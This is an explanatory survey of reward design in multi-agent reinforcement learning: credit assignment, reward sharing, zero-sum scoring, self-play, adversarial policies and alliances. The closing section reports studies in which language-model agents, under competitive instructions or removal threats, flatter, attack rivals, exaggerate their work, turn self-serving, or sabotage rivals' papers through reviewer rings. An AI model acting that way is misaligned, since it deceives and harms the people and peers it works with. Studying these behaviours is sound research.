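The two agents that keep lifting the south crate for 2 points, although the north one is worth 10, are stuck in such an equilibrium. Penalties for failed attempts make these traps worse. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a predator-prey game in which several predators move around a 10-by-10 grid. If at least two of them use the "capture" action next to the prey at the same time, every predator receives 10. A predator that tries it alone receives a penalty of $-p$. Never trying is therefore an equilibrium, because a predator that tries while the others don't only receives the penalty.

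Whether learners fall into this equilibrium depends on $p$. Each predator has six actions. Suppose A and B are both next to the prey and B is still acting at random, so B attempts a capture one time in six. A's average reward for an attempt is then $(10 - 5p)/6$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds 2. A learns to stop trying, after which B's attempts always fail, and B stops too. At $p = 10$, an attempt is worthwhile only if the partner tries at least half the time, which is more often than a beginner does. If the team shares the penalty as well, the threshold for $p$ rises only from 2 to 2.5.

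Even without penalties, independent learners can struggle to coordinate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier in which two Q-learners with a common reward failed to solve a stateless game with only three actions per player. Neither learner could distinguish its partner's exploration from randomness in the environment.

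Unequal skill can also leave one agent idle. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player soccer team that is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. One player learns to score sooner than the other. The team then does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. The name is slightly misleading, because leaving the shots to the better player is best for the team at their current skill levels. However, this equilibrium produces fewer goals than one in which both players are useful.

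### Noise and idleness in teams of two and ten

Agents can also become idle because the reward carries too little information about their own actions. Suppose each agent either works or idles on every step. A working agent finds a token half the time, and an idle one never does. All of agent A's teammates work. The table compares working and idling for A when A keeps its own points and when the team adds all its points together.

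| | Own reward | Shared, 2 agents | Shared, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average reward when working | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| A's average reward when idle | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation due to teammates' luck | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an idle step brings more than a working step | 0% | 12.5% | 32% |
| Tries of each action needed to tell them apart | 4 | 12 | 76 |

The last row gives the number of tries needed for the average gap in reward between working and idling to reach twice its standard error. Working is worth half a token more in every column, but each additional teammate adds noise to A's reward. In a team of ten, if A idles on one step and works on another, the idle step has about a one-in-three chance of yielding the higher reward.

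The idle agent also collects reward for other agents' work. It receives half as much as a working agent in the team of two, and 90 percent as much in the team of ten. The simplest policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In the team of ten, an idle step is followed by an average reward of 4.5, so the update reinforces idling almost as strongly as working.

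Still, an agent that idles in this game has made a mistake, and enough data would correct it. Idling can be the better choice for an agent if working reduces its own reward. Suppose the team divides its tokens equally and each working agent loses 0.1 from its own share. In the team of two, working adds 0.25 to A's share before this deduction, so A should work. In the team of ten it adds only 0.05, so A should idle, and more data would only make A surer of this. Idling here is *free-riding* in the strict sense, because A saves 0.1 tokens while the team loses 0.5.

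An early experiment with simple learners ran into both the noise and the difficulty of identifying an idle agent. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, placed agents on a map of nine connected cells. One character, Good, left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and another, Evil, left negative ones. The experiment compared three scoring rules:

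- *Split:* each agent kept what it collected, and agents in the same cell divided the reward there.
- *Pooled:* each agent received the average of all agents' rewards.
- *Teams:* agents pooled their rewards within each of two competing teams.

In one comparison, three learning algorithms shared the map with an agent that moved at random. The learners still scored below 0.02 after 10,000 steps under the split rule, while a hand-written agent that followed Good scored slightly above 0.5 when it had a map to itself. The average was even worse under the pooled rule. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which made each agent's reward depend on every agent's movements. Pooling did slightly better than splitting without the random agent and with many more steps. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning, benefited most.

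The very low scores have another cause, however. These algorithms kept a table with an entry for every situation, and each extra agent multiplied the number of situations. Comparing split and pooled rewards is fairer because the tables were the same size in both cases, but the differences were small.

Two Q-learning agents played against two SARSA agents, and in each team one member averaged around 0.13 while the other stayed close to 0. This gap doesn't establish that the weaker members had stopped contributing, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues sorted the members of each team into better and worse before averaging the results. Sorting them this way produces a gap even between two equally good agents, since one of them will usually be luckier.

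### Difference rewards

Working out which agent's actions caused a reward is called *credit assignment*. The most direct method is the *difference reward*, which subtracts what the team would have earned anyway. For agent A on a single step, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Record the team reward $G$ for the actions that the agents actually took.
2. Replace A's action with a fixed default, such as standing still. Leave the other agents' actions as they were and work out what the team would have earned.
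3. Subtract the second number from the first.

In symbols, with $c$ for the default action and $\mathbf{a}_{-A}$ for the other agents' actions,

$$D_A = G(a_A, \mathbf{a}_{-A}) - G(c, \mathbf{a}_{-A})$$

Say the team of ten collects six tokens on one step, including one found by A. Without A it would have collected five, so A's difference reward is 1. On the next step A idles and its teammates find three tokens. Without A they would still have found three, so A's difference reward is 0. The teammates' luck cancels out, so A can tell working from idling after about 4 tries of each instead of 76.

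A's difference reward equals its own score in this example, but only because the agents don't affect one another. When they do, the two can be very different:

| What happens | Team reward | Team reward without A's action | A's own score | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes a token that B would otherwise have taken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B lift a crate worth 10 and split the points | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
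| A takes a token but blocks B's 5-point delivery | 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 |

Difference rewards needn't add up to the team reward. In the crate example, A and B each receive 10 although the team earned only 10 in total. This would be a problem if somebody had to pay the rewards in money, but a training algorithm can use rewards that add up to any total.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on A's action, so when A switches actions, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team reward. Whatever is best for the team is therefore still best for A. But the bad equilibria also remain. When both agents are at the south crate, A's difference reward is 2 for staying and 0 for going north alone, so A stays even though its reward now measures exactly what its action contributes.

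Step 2 is the main practical obstacle because it requires calculating the outcome of something that didn't happen. Sunehag and colleagues, who trace the method to Tumer and Wolpert, say that difference rewards are easy to learn from but can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state. A simulator can replay a single step with A standing still, but that misses how A's absence would change what its teammates did later in a long game. A team of physical robots can't replay the step at all.

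### Learning each agent's contribution

*Value decomposition* tries to get similar information from the team reward alone. Sunehag and colleagues give each agent a network that estimates a value $Q_i$ from that agent's own observations and actions, and add the results:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_N$$

Training compares the sum with the team's actual rewards and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. This is somewhat like using regression to estimate the price of each item from the totals of many bills. If B is next to a token and about to take it, B's network can account for that point, so the point is no longer credited to A's action. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these choices maximize the sum. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that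 the individual values are strictly speaking utilities, because no single $Q_i$ estimates an expected return.

Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, where each player could see only a few squares ahead. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either player picked up an item and 5 when the player delivered it. Over ten training runs per task, value decomposition did much better than both independent learners that received the team reward and a central learner that chose both players' actions.

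It didn't always prevent idleness. In the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became idle unless both used the same network weights, so that each could use what the other learned. Adding a label to tell the agents apart let the pair master the task. But shared weights caused problems in Checkers, where one player's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's.

A sum is also a rather limited model. It can't represent an action that is good only if a teammate does the same thing at the same moment. In the capture game, consider again two predators next to the prey, both acting at random and sharing any penalty. A sum fitted to their results ranks capturing below every other action once the penalty exceeds 2.5, the same limit as for an independent learner. QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a neural network. As Du and colleagues explain, it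 requires only that the team's value never falls when an individual agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

This covers many more games, but not the capture game, where A's better action depends on what B is doing.

*Counterfactual baselines* apply the idea behind difference rewards to policy-gradient methods. The best-known version, COMA (short for Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), trains a central network, the critic, to estimate the team's return for any joint action. To judge A's action, it subtracts the average estimate over everything A might have done, weighted by how likely A was to do it:

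$$\text{credit}_A = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_A(a' \mid s)\, Q(s, (a', \mathbf{a}_{-A}))$$

In the team of ten, if A works 60 percent of the time and we consider only the current step, the critic's estimates are 5 if A works and 4.5 if it idles, so the baseline is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 4.8$. Working gets a credit of +0.2 and idling gets −0.3. The update now makes idling less likely, whereas the raw team reward of about 4.5 made it more likely. Unlike a difference reward, this method doesn't require replaying the environment, but the credits are only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

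Value decomposition networks and COMA first appeared in 2017 and QMIX in 2018, and newer work still builds on them. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list value decomposition among the prominent approaches and build their own method on QMIX. They also show how easily value decomposition fails. Their simplest test has two agents and two boxes. The agents must push the same box to a wall, because one agent alone barely moves it. The agents receive 100 points if a box reaches the wall and −1 if they run out of time.

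Plain QMIX failed this test, and so did three methods designed to improve exploration. The agents almost never succeeded together, so they had almost no reward to learn from. Credit assignment divides up a reward that the team has already earned, so it can't help much before the first success. Park and colleagues solved the task by adding a second reward, which favored joint effects on parts of the environment that rarely changed, in this case the positions of the boxes. To measure those effects, they compared each agent's action with random alternatives, much as COMA does.

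Du and colleagues noted in 2023 that rewards given only at the end of an episode were poorly understood, and that attempts to divide them among agents had worked only on a small scale. The benefits of central training were still unsettled in 2026. Before measuring coordination among trained predators, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) recorded competing predictions about whether centrally trained predators would coordinate more than independent learners. Its main prediction was that predators would coordinate little in this task under any method.

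### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's engineers took a simpler approach to the noise in a shared reward, which was to introduce the sharing gradually. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, controlled a team of five characters called heroes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each hero's reward was

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

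where $\rho_i$ is the hero's individual reward, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average and $\tau$ (tau) is the *team spirit*. At $\tau = 0$ each hero keeps its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the average. A further step subtracted the other team's average, so that rewards across the two teams added up to zero.

A team spirit of $\tau$ corresponds to a weight on others of $w = \tau/(5 - 4\tau)$ for each teammate. The middle of the scale is more selfish than it sounds. At a team spirit of 0.5, each teammate's reward has only a sixth of the weight of the hero's own, and at 0.8 it has 0.44 of that weight.

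The engineers wanted team spirit to reach $\tau = 1$, since only the team's success mattered. They started lower so that, while a hero was still learning to move and fight, its reward would reflect whether its own actions worked. The original training run eventually reached 1, and a later run from scratch, called Rerun, went from 0.3 to 0.8.

OpenAI tested fixed values of $\tau$ in smaller training runs. On its skill scale, random play scored 0, a scripted opponent about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. Below a score of 125, heroes with no team spirit ($\tau = 0$) improved fastest. Settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and at scores of 150 and 175 the best setting was 0.5. This is good evidence for starting with a low $\tau$. But the experiments stopped long before championship level, so the idea that full sharing works best late in training remained a hypothesis.

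Even at $\tau = 0$, the heroes shared some rewards. Winning the game gave every hero 5 points, and destroying towers also brought team rewards, while a death penalized only the hero that died. In a separate experiment, OpenAI removed all the intermediate rewards, leaving only the team reward for the result of the game. The heroes still learned to beat the scripted opponent consistently but needed much more training, which suggests that noise in a shared reward can make learning very slow without preventing it.

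Low team spirit may have caused its own problem in Rerun, where the heroes' skill declined after they began to use an expensive item called Divine Rapier. The item falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. The original run hadn't shown this problem, but its engineers had added the item only after team spirit reached 1. They suspect that an item that can pass between heroes makes individual rewards more erratic. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, because a teammate picking up the item can change an individual score a lot while hardly changing the team's average.

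### Predators that did better without sharing

Defenders of shared reward can reasonably say that noise and idleness are credit assignment problems that better methods will remove, but a study of simulated hunting is a difficult case for this defense. In *Sharing is Not Needed*, a 2021 workshop paper, Zhao, Tang and colleagues asked whether animals need to share their catch to hunt together. They trained groups of predators to chase one prey, which was also a learning agent, around a field with obstacles. A predator bit the prey by running into it, and one bite in five killed it.

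Each kill brought a fixed reward, which the predators divided according to their distance $d_i$ from the kill:

$$\text{share}_i \propto (d_i + 1 - k)^{-s}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and $s$ is the "selfish index". At $s = 0$ all predators receive equal shares. In an illustration where four predators share a reward of 10 for a kill, each gets 2.5 at $s = 0$, while at $s = 2$ they get 4, 3, 1.7 and 1.3. Zhao and colleagues used seven values of $s$, up to 10,000, where the nearest predator gets almost all of the reward. At every value of $s$, each predator also received a penalty proportional to the force it used to move.

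Every group trained for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps. The algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that takes account of what all the agents observe and do, so these weren't independent learners with no information about their teammates. Zhao and colleagues then counted kills per episode against prey drawn at random from all the trained prey:

- *Group size.* Kills rose steadily with the number of predators when they were selfish. When they shared equally, larger groups did no better than small ones, or slightly worse. In groups of six, a higher selfish index meant more kills.
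- *Cost of movement.* Equal sharers earned nothing once the cost setting reached 0.01, and even a small cost made them almost stop moving. Selfish predators still hunted well at the highest cost.
- *Speed of the prey.* Faster prey reduced everyone's kills, but the most selfish predators did best at every speed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether sharing could at least preserve good hunting. They took predators that had learned to hunt selfishly and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with equal shares. At a cost setting of 0.02, the predators' kills fell significantly. They conclude that successful hunting isn't a Nash equilibrium when predators share the reward.

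At first sight this conflicts with the proof that the best joint policy is always an equilibrium under a shared reward. It doesn't, because the predators shared the catch but not the effort. Suppose a kill is worth 10, chasing costs a predator 1, and a group of six kills the prey with probability 0.9 if all of them chase and 0.6 if one stays behind. The sixth predator's choices are:

| | Chase | Stay behind |
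|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, private effort | $9/6 - 1 = 0.5$ | $6/6 = 1$ |
| The killer takes everything, private effort | $9/6 - 1 = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Group total, with everyone's effort included | $9 - 6 = 3$ | $6 - 5 = 1$ |

The second row assumes that all chasing predators are equally likely to make the kill. Chasing has the same expected reward in the first two rows, but a predator that stays behind gets 1 with equal shares and nothing if the killer takes everything. In the third row, where the pool includes the costs, the sixth predator should chase.

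Better credit assignment wouldn't help in the first row. A predator that knew exactly how chasing affected its own reward would still stay behind, because chasing adds 3 to the group's reward but only 0.5 to its own, less than the 1 it loses by chasing. A difference reward based on the group's total, including such losses, would solve the problem, since chasing would then bring 2 and staying behind 0. This would change the predator's incentives, whereas a more accurate critic only improves its estimates.

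The defense therefore holds for agents that share all rewards and penalties, like Sunehag and colleagues' pairs in Fetch. An idle agent there is failing to maximize its own reward, and methods that isolate its contribution can correct this. The defense doesn't hold for Zhao and colleagues' predators, whose idleness under equal shares was probably close to the best they could do for themselves. The hunting study doesn't show how a fully common reward would have performed when movement was penalized, because it never pooled the movement penalties. Zhao and colleagues describe coordination through sharing as a special case that arises when movement carries no penalty.

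A different pursuit experiment had the opposite result. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021), some pursuers received the sum of the whole team's rewards, and others received a reward only for catching the evader themselves. The pursuers with the team's sum caught it significantly more often. They did so even at half the evader's speed, whereas the individually rewarded pursuers declined quickly once they were no faster than the evader. Pursuers that slow can't succeed by chasing the evader directly, so one of them has to cut off its escape. If a teammate then makes the catch, the pursuer that blocked the way gets full credit under the team's sum but nothing under individual reward. In the hunting study with equal shares, one of six predators making the same move would have received a sixth of the reward for the kill, minus the full penalty for getting there.

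The hunting results also differ from those of Willis and colleagues, who found that partial sharing worked better than a full team reward in their apple and river games. Among the predators, more selfish rewards worked better, and fully selfish rewards worked best. This is probably because a predator that makes a kill already benefits from it, while an agent that cleans a river mostly helps others and needs a share of their apples to make the work worthwhile.

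## Zero-sum and relative scoring: when a rival's loss pays

Agents with a fully shared reward gain nothing by hurting each other, but under relative scoring they can gain a lot. With two agents, A's lead over B grows by 1 whether A earns a point or B loses one, so A should do whichever is easier. If A needs three steps to reach a token but only one to spoil a token of B's, it should spoil B's token first. The reward also doesn't depend on the total score. Final scores of 7–3 and 4–0 both give A a reward of 4, although the agents earned six fewer points in total in the second game.

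### Minimax play

Suppose a pile of three tokens lies on the left of the map and a single token on the right. A has time to visit one side, B has time to guard one side, and they choose at the same moment. A collects whatever it finds unguarded. B never collects anything, so under own reward it would have no reason to guard. Under relative score, B's reward is the negative of A's. The table gives A's reward:

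| | B guards left | B guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | 0 | 3 |
| **A goes right** | 1 | 0 |

If A always goes left, it gets nothing once B learns to guard the left. If A instead goes left with probability $p$, it collects $1-p$ tokens on average when B guards left and $3p$ when B guards right. The smaller of these averages is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/4$, and A then averages 3/4 of a token whatever B does. Game theorists call this *minimax* play, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case.

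It may look odd that A visits the bigger pile only one time in four, but B will usually be guarding it. B's own minimax policy is to guard left three times in four, which holds A to an average of 3/4. The two averages agree, and by the minimax theorem they agree in every finite zero-sum game between two players. If $M$ is the table of A's rewards, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which A and B choose their actions,

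$$\max_x \min_y x^\top M y = \min_y \max_x x^\top M y = V$$

where $V$ is the value of the game. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that in principle neither player in such a game needs to adapt to the other. Minimax play is cautious, though. If B always guarded right, A could collect three tokens every time by going left, while the minimax policy would still average 3/4.

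### Harm with several rivals

With more than two agents, a designer can score each one against the average of the others:

$$R_i = x_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} x_j$$

The rewards still add up to zero, but each rival's score now has a weight of only $-1/(n-1)$. An attack that costs the attacker $c$ and takes $h$ from one rival changes the attacker's reward by $-c + h/(n-1)$. With one rival, this is the harm condition for two agents. For an attack that costs 1 and does 3 damage, rewards change as follows:

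| Number of rivals | Attacker | Victim | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | (none) |
| 2 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.67 | +1.33 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −2.75 | +1 |

With four rivals, attacking no longer benefits the attacker, who loses 1 point while its rivals' average falls by only 0.75. Each of the three bystanders gains 1 in relative score without losing any points, because the attacker's loss of 1 and the victim's loss of 3 lower the average of the bystander's four rivals by 1. Attacking in a large group is therefore a bit like cleaning the river in Cleanup, since bystanders benefit from it but would rather someone else did it.

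Suppose four agents all attack the fifth. Each attacker's reward rises by 2.75. If only three attack, the one that holds back gains 3. All four prefer a joint attack to no attack, but each does best by leaving the attack to the others, so the joint attack is itself a social dilemma.

These results apply to an attack that lowers the attacker's own score and hits a single rival. If the attack doesn't lower the attacker's score, it increases the attacker's reward in a group of any size. An attack that hits every rival can also increase it. If each of the four rivals loses 3, their average falls by 3, and the attacker's reward rises by 2 after subtracting the 1 point it loses by attacking. The designer could also subtract the rivals' total score instead of their average. This gives each rival's score a weight of −1, so the attack on a single rival is worth +2 again, but the rewards of three or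 more agents no longer add up to zero.

### Rank and winner-take-all scoring

Suppose five agents, A to E, have 10, 9, 5, 4 and 1 points near the end of a game. If each is scored against the average of the others, the same attack lowers the attacker's score by 0.25, whichever rival it hits.

If only the agent with the highest score gets a reward, B gains only by attacking A, which puts B ahead by 8 points to 7. A rule that rewards every place in the ranking also gives D a reason to attack C, since doing so puts D ahead by 3 to 2. Under both rules, agents attack their closest competitor, and the points they give up to do so hardly matter as long as they move up. If the game isn't over, A has a similar reason to attack B first. C, D and E can't win with a single attack, but each of them can decide whether A or B does. Under winner-take-all scoring, their rewards are the same in both cases,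 so training gives them no reason to prefer either winner.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes contest theory as the study of how agents spend effort to improve their chances of success. In a standard model, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If two contestants compete for a prize worth 10, each spends 2.5 in equilibrium, so together they spend half the prize's value. Five contestants spend 1.6 each, or 8 in total. This effort is wasted for the group, because someone would have won the prize anyway. But a designer who wants skilled agents may care more about the effort than about the prize.

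### Opponents of matching strength

A beginner that plays only against a champion loses every game, so it gets the same reward whatever it tries and learns nothing. An agent that always wins has the same problem. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and the outcome usually stays uncertain.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used this method to train simulated humanoid and four-legged agents to compete in sumo wrestling, penalty shootouts, a race to opposite goals, and a game in which one agent tried to block the other's way. Winners received a reward of 1,000 and losers −1,000. Not all the games were strictly zero-sum, because both agents received −1,000 for a draw in sumo or the race.

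The agents learned to duck, block with their arms, and feint before kicking. One sumo wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. The reward contained no term for any of these moves. Because an agent that can't walk will rarely win by chance, the agents also received rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward during roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training. In sumo and the shootout, agents that kept these extra rewards throughout training lost to agents that were later rewarded only for winning.

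In self-play, training against the latest version of the opponent often let one agent get ahead early, and the other never recovered. Training against older versions worked better. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four ways of choosing opponents and had them play each other. Among humanoids, agents that had faced only the latest version won 25 percent of their games, while those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63 percent.

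Some of the skill carried over to a task without an opponent. In simulated wind, a humanoid trained to sumo wrestle stayed upright for an average of 372 steps at the lowest force, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained to walk. At the highest force, the averages were 123 and 95. This is evidence that wrestling teaches balance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the walker had never trained to withstand a push.

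### Self-play for language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker game) and a negotiation game. The models were trained on the score, not just told about it. One model played both sides, and at the end of each game, each side received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

Since the two sides' rewards always cancel out, Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the rewards for each side of each game and subtracted it from that side's reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, for example, a win worth 1 counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent.

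The table gives the models' average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. None of the game training used problems from these tests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
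| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the best average for every model, but the large gains were all in base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models may therefore have learned some things that ordinary later training would have taught them anyway.

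Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned habits of reasoning in the games and then used them in mathematics. The models worked through cases one by one in 71 percent of their mathematics answers and 72 percent of their games. They calculated expected values in only 28 percent of their mathematics answers, compared with 78 percent of their games.

The case for training against equally matched opponents is stronger. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its gains in reasoning leveled off once it found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won 50 to 53 percent of its games against its own recent versions throughout training.

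It's less clear that the games had to be zero-sum. Liu and colleagues did not train on cooperative games, which they leave to future work. *MARSHAL* (2025) used self-play on both cooperative and competitive two-player games, and reports that the skills carried over to systems of several language models working together. Perhaps the benefit comes from a partner that improves along with the learner, whether or not it is a rival. *MARSHAL* also warns that larger groups would make non-stationarity and credit assignment considerably harder to handle.

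### Winning because the opponent fails

A reward for winning is the same whether the winner played well or the loser fell over. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took trained agents from Bansal and colleagues' games, froze their policies and trained new opponents against them. The new opponents reliably beat most of these agents after less than 3 percent as much training time. They won without running, kicking or blocking. In two of the games they never stood up, and won because seeing them on the ground led the other agent to make mistakes. In the blocking game, the original agent won almost every time when Gleave and colleagues hid the new opponent's position from it.

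A minimax policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so the defeated agents were far from minimax play, even after at least 680 million steps of self-play. Self-play tests a policy only against opponents that resemble it. Gleave and colleagues could protect an agent by training it further against the opponent that had beaten it, but when they trained a new opponent against the improved agent, the new opponent beat it too.

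*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a similar weakness in a leading Go program. Without its usual look-ahead search, the program lost nearly every game to one such opponent while estimating its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The paper conjectures that these games were very different from the program's self-play games.

A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of general skill, particularly when it comes from games against a single opponent. The opponents still won legitimately, since they had learned to do exactly what they were rewarded for.

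### Two sellers in one market

The contests so far had a winner by design. Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, added competition to a task that doesn't need one. Two trained agents each had to sell 500,000 shares of the same stock within 60 days. Every sale pushed the simulated price down, for both of them. Their goal was to keep the *shortfall* low, meaning the gap between what the shares were worth at the start and what the agent got for them. Bao and Liu compared three scoring rules:

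- *Independent:* each agent kept its own reward.
- *Pooled:* both agents received the average of the two rewards.
- *Competitive:* the agent that did better kept its reward, and the other received its own reward minus the leader's.

The competitive rule isn't zero-sum. If the agents earn 0.6 and 0.5, the rule gives them 0.6 and −0.1, which add up to 0.5. The other agent's reward has a weight of −1 for the agent that is behind and 0 for the leader, though the leader still has a strong incentive to stay ahead.

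After 1,500 episodes under the competitive rule, both agents were selling well and had about the same shortfall. Over the next 500 episodes, one agent learned to outperform the other, and the combined shortfall rose sharply. It ended about twice as high as under the other two rules, and each agent was worse off than with independent rewards. By the end, one agent was selling all its shares on the first day.

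Selling early lets an agent get out before its rival's sales lower the price, and it leaves the rival holding stock that is worth less. The agents didn't need a competitive reward to learn this, however. In a separate test, an agent apparently trained on its own reward learned to sell everything within two days when it shared the market with a steady seller, compared with about 20 days when it had the market to itself.

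Pooling rewards did no better than independent rewards, although it might have been expected to help because each agent's sales lower the other's price. The study may have been too imprecise to detect a small benefit, since even after 10,000 episodes the agents' best shortfall was roughly 20 percent higher than the theoretical optimum. The damage under the competitive rule was too large to be explained by this imprecision.

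### Alliances against a third player

Hughes and colleagues explain that the minimax theorem has no general counterpart for zero-sum games with three or more players. An agent's results then depend on whom the others side with. They studied this in Gifting, a game in which each of three players starts with five chips of its own color. On every turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When the players have none of their own chips left, the player who has received the most chips gets a reward of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

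If everyone discards, all three tie with no chips and receive 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips, they receive 1/2 each and the third receives nothing. No player can therefore guarantee itself more than 0, because the other two can always exchange chips. But an exchange requires trust, because the player who receives a chip first can keep it, discard its own and win outright.

Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners on this game, and all three quickly stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied whatever the first learner did, the first learner learned to give, and the pair shared the prize. So a learner could benefit from a partner that reliably reciprocated, but two learners couldn't develop that reciprocity on their own.

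Contracts solved this problem. On each turn, every agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated during training. Hughes and colleagues also replaced forced compliance with a penalty of 1 for breaking a deal. Alliances still formed, but agents gave less, and only after training had made them sign some contracts at random. Without the random signing, they would have learned early that signing leads to penalties and stopped doing it.

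Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic activity, which contracts stimulate. The comparison needs some care because the three rewards always add up to 1, so contracts help the agents that sign them without increasing the group's total reward.

They call this an *alliance dilemma*, where two players in a larger zero-sum game face a social dilemma between themselves, given what the others do. To see how common it is, they generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games, with two actions per player, and tried different fixed policies for one of the players. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of these policies put the other two in a social dilemma. That figure uses a broad definition, which includes cases where a player defects only out of fear that its partner will. Only 12 percent of those games also meet the stricter condition that mutual cooperation is better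 than taking turns exploiting each other.

### Language models with instructions to win

In several recent experiments, the competitive score existed only in the instructions, and the models had no training on it.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time discuss a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser "will be removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first. In another version, a neutral judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round. Another language model rated the debaters for flattery, inflammatory language, attacks on others and exaggerated claims about their own work. These four ratings make up the "over-competition" score.

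| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

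The competitive instructions cut factuality by nearly half on the essays and by almost two thirds on the research questions, both open-ended tasks. They had a much smaller effect on the search questions. The judge reduced over-competition on every task, but it also halved accuracy on the search questions, possibly because its comments discouraged the guesses that such questions need.

Ma and colleagues also ran debates with ten models, and over-competition was lower than with four on all three tasks. One might expect this if harming any one rival matters less in a bigger group, but six of the ten models were new, so the difference may have nothing to do with group size. The instructions also combined a single winner with a threat of removal, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

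Other models have been less aggressive under pressure. In Hansen and Tonini's *The Energy Society* (2026), language models used up energy by generating text and regained it by completing jobs or receiving donations. An agent that ran out was switched off. Even with competitive goals, the agents rarely chose direct sabotage, although they became more self-serving in subtler ways. With cooperative goals, some donated energy to revive others even when this meant being switched off themselves.

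In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), agents sabotaged rivals much more often when they belonged to a group. Fifty agents based on language models submitted papers and reviewed their rivals' papers, and ten of them were split into two "rings" of five allies. In two versions of the simulation, ring members using a DeepSeek model took 75 and 80 percent of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12 and 20 percent for reviewers outside the rings. A ring has more reason to sabotage than a single reviewer because several of its members can benefit from one rejected paper. The paper reports more sabotage than this incentive explains, and links the rest to a known tendency of language models to favor their own group.

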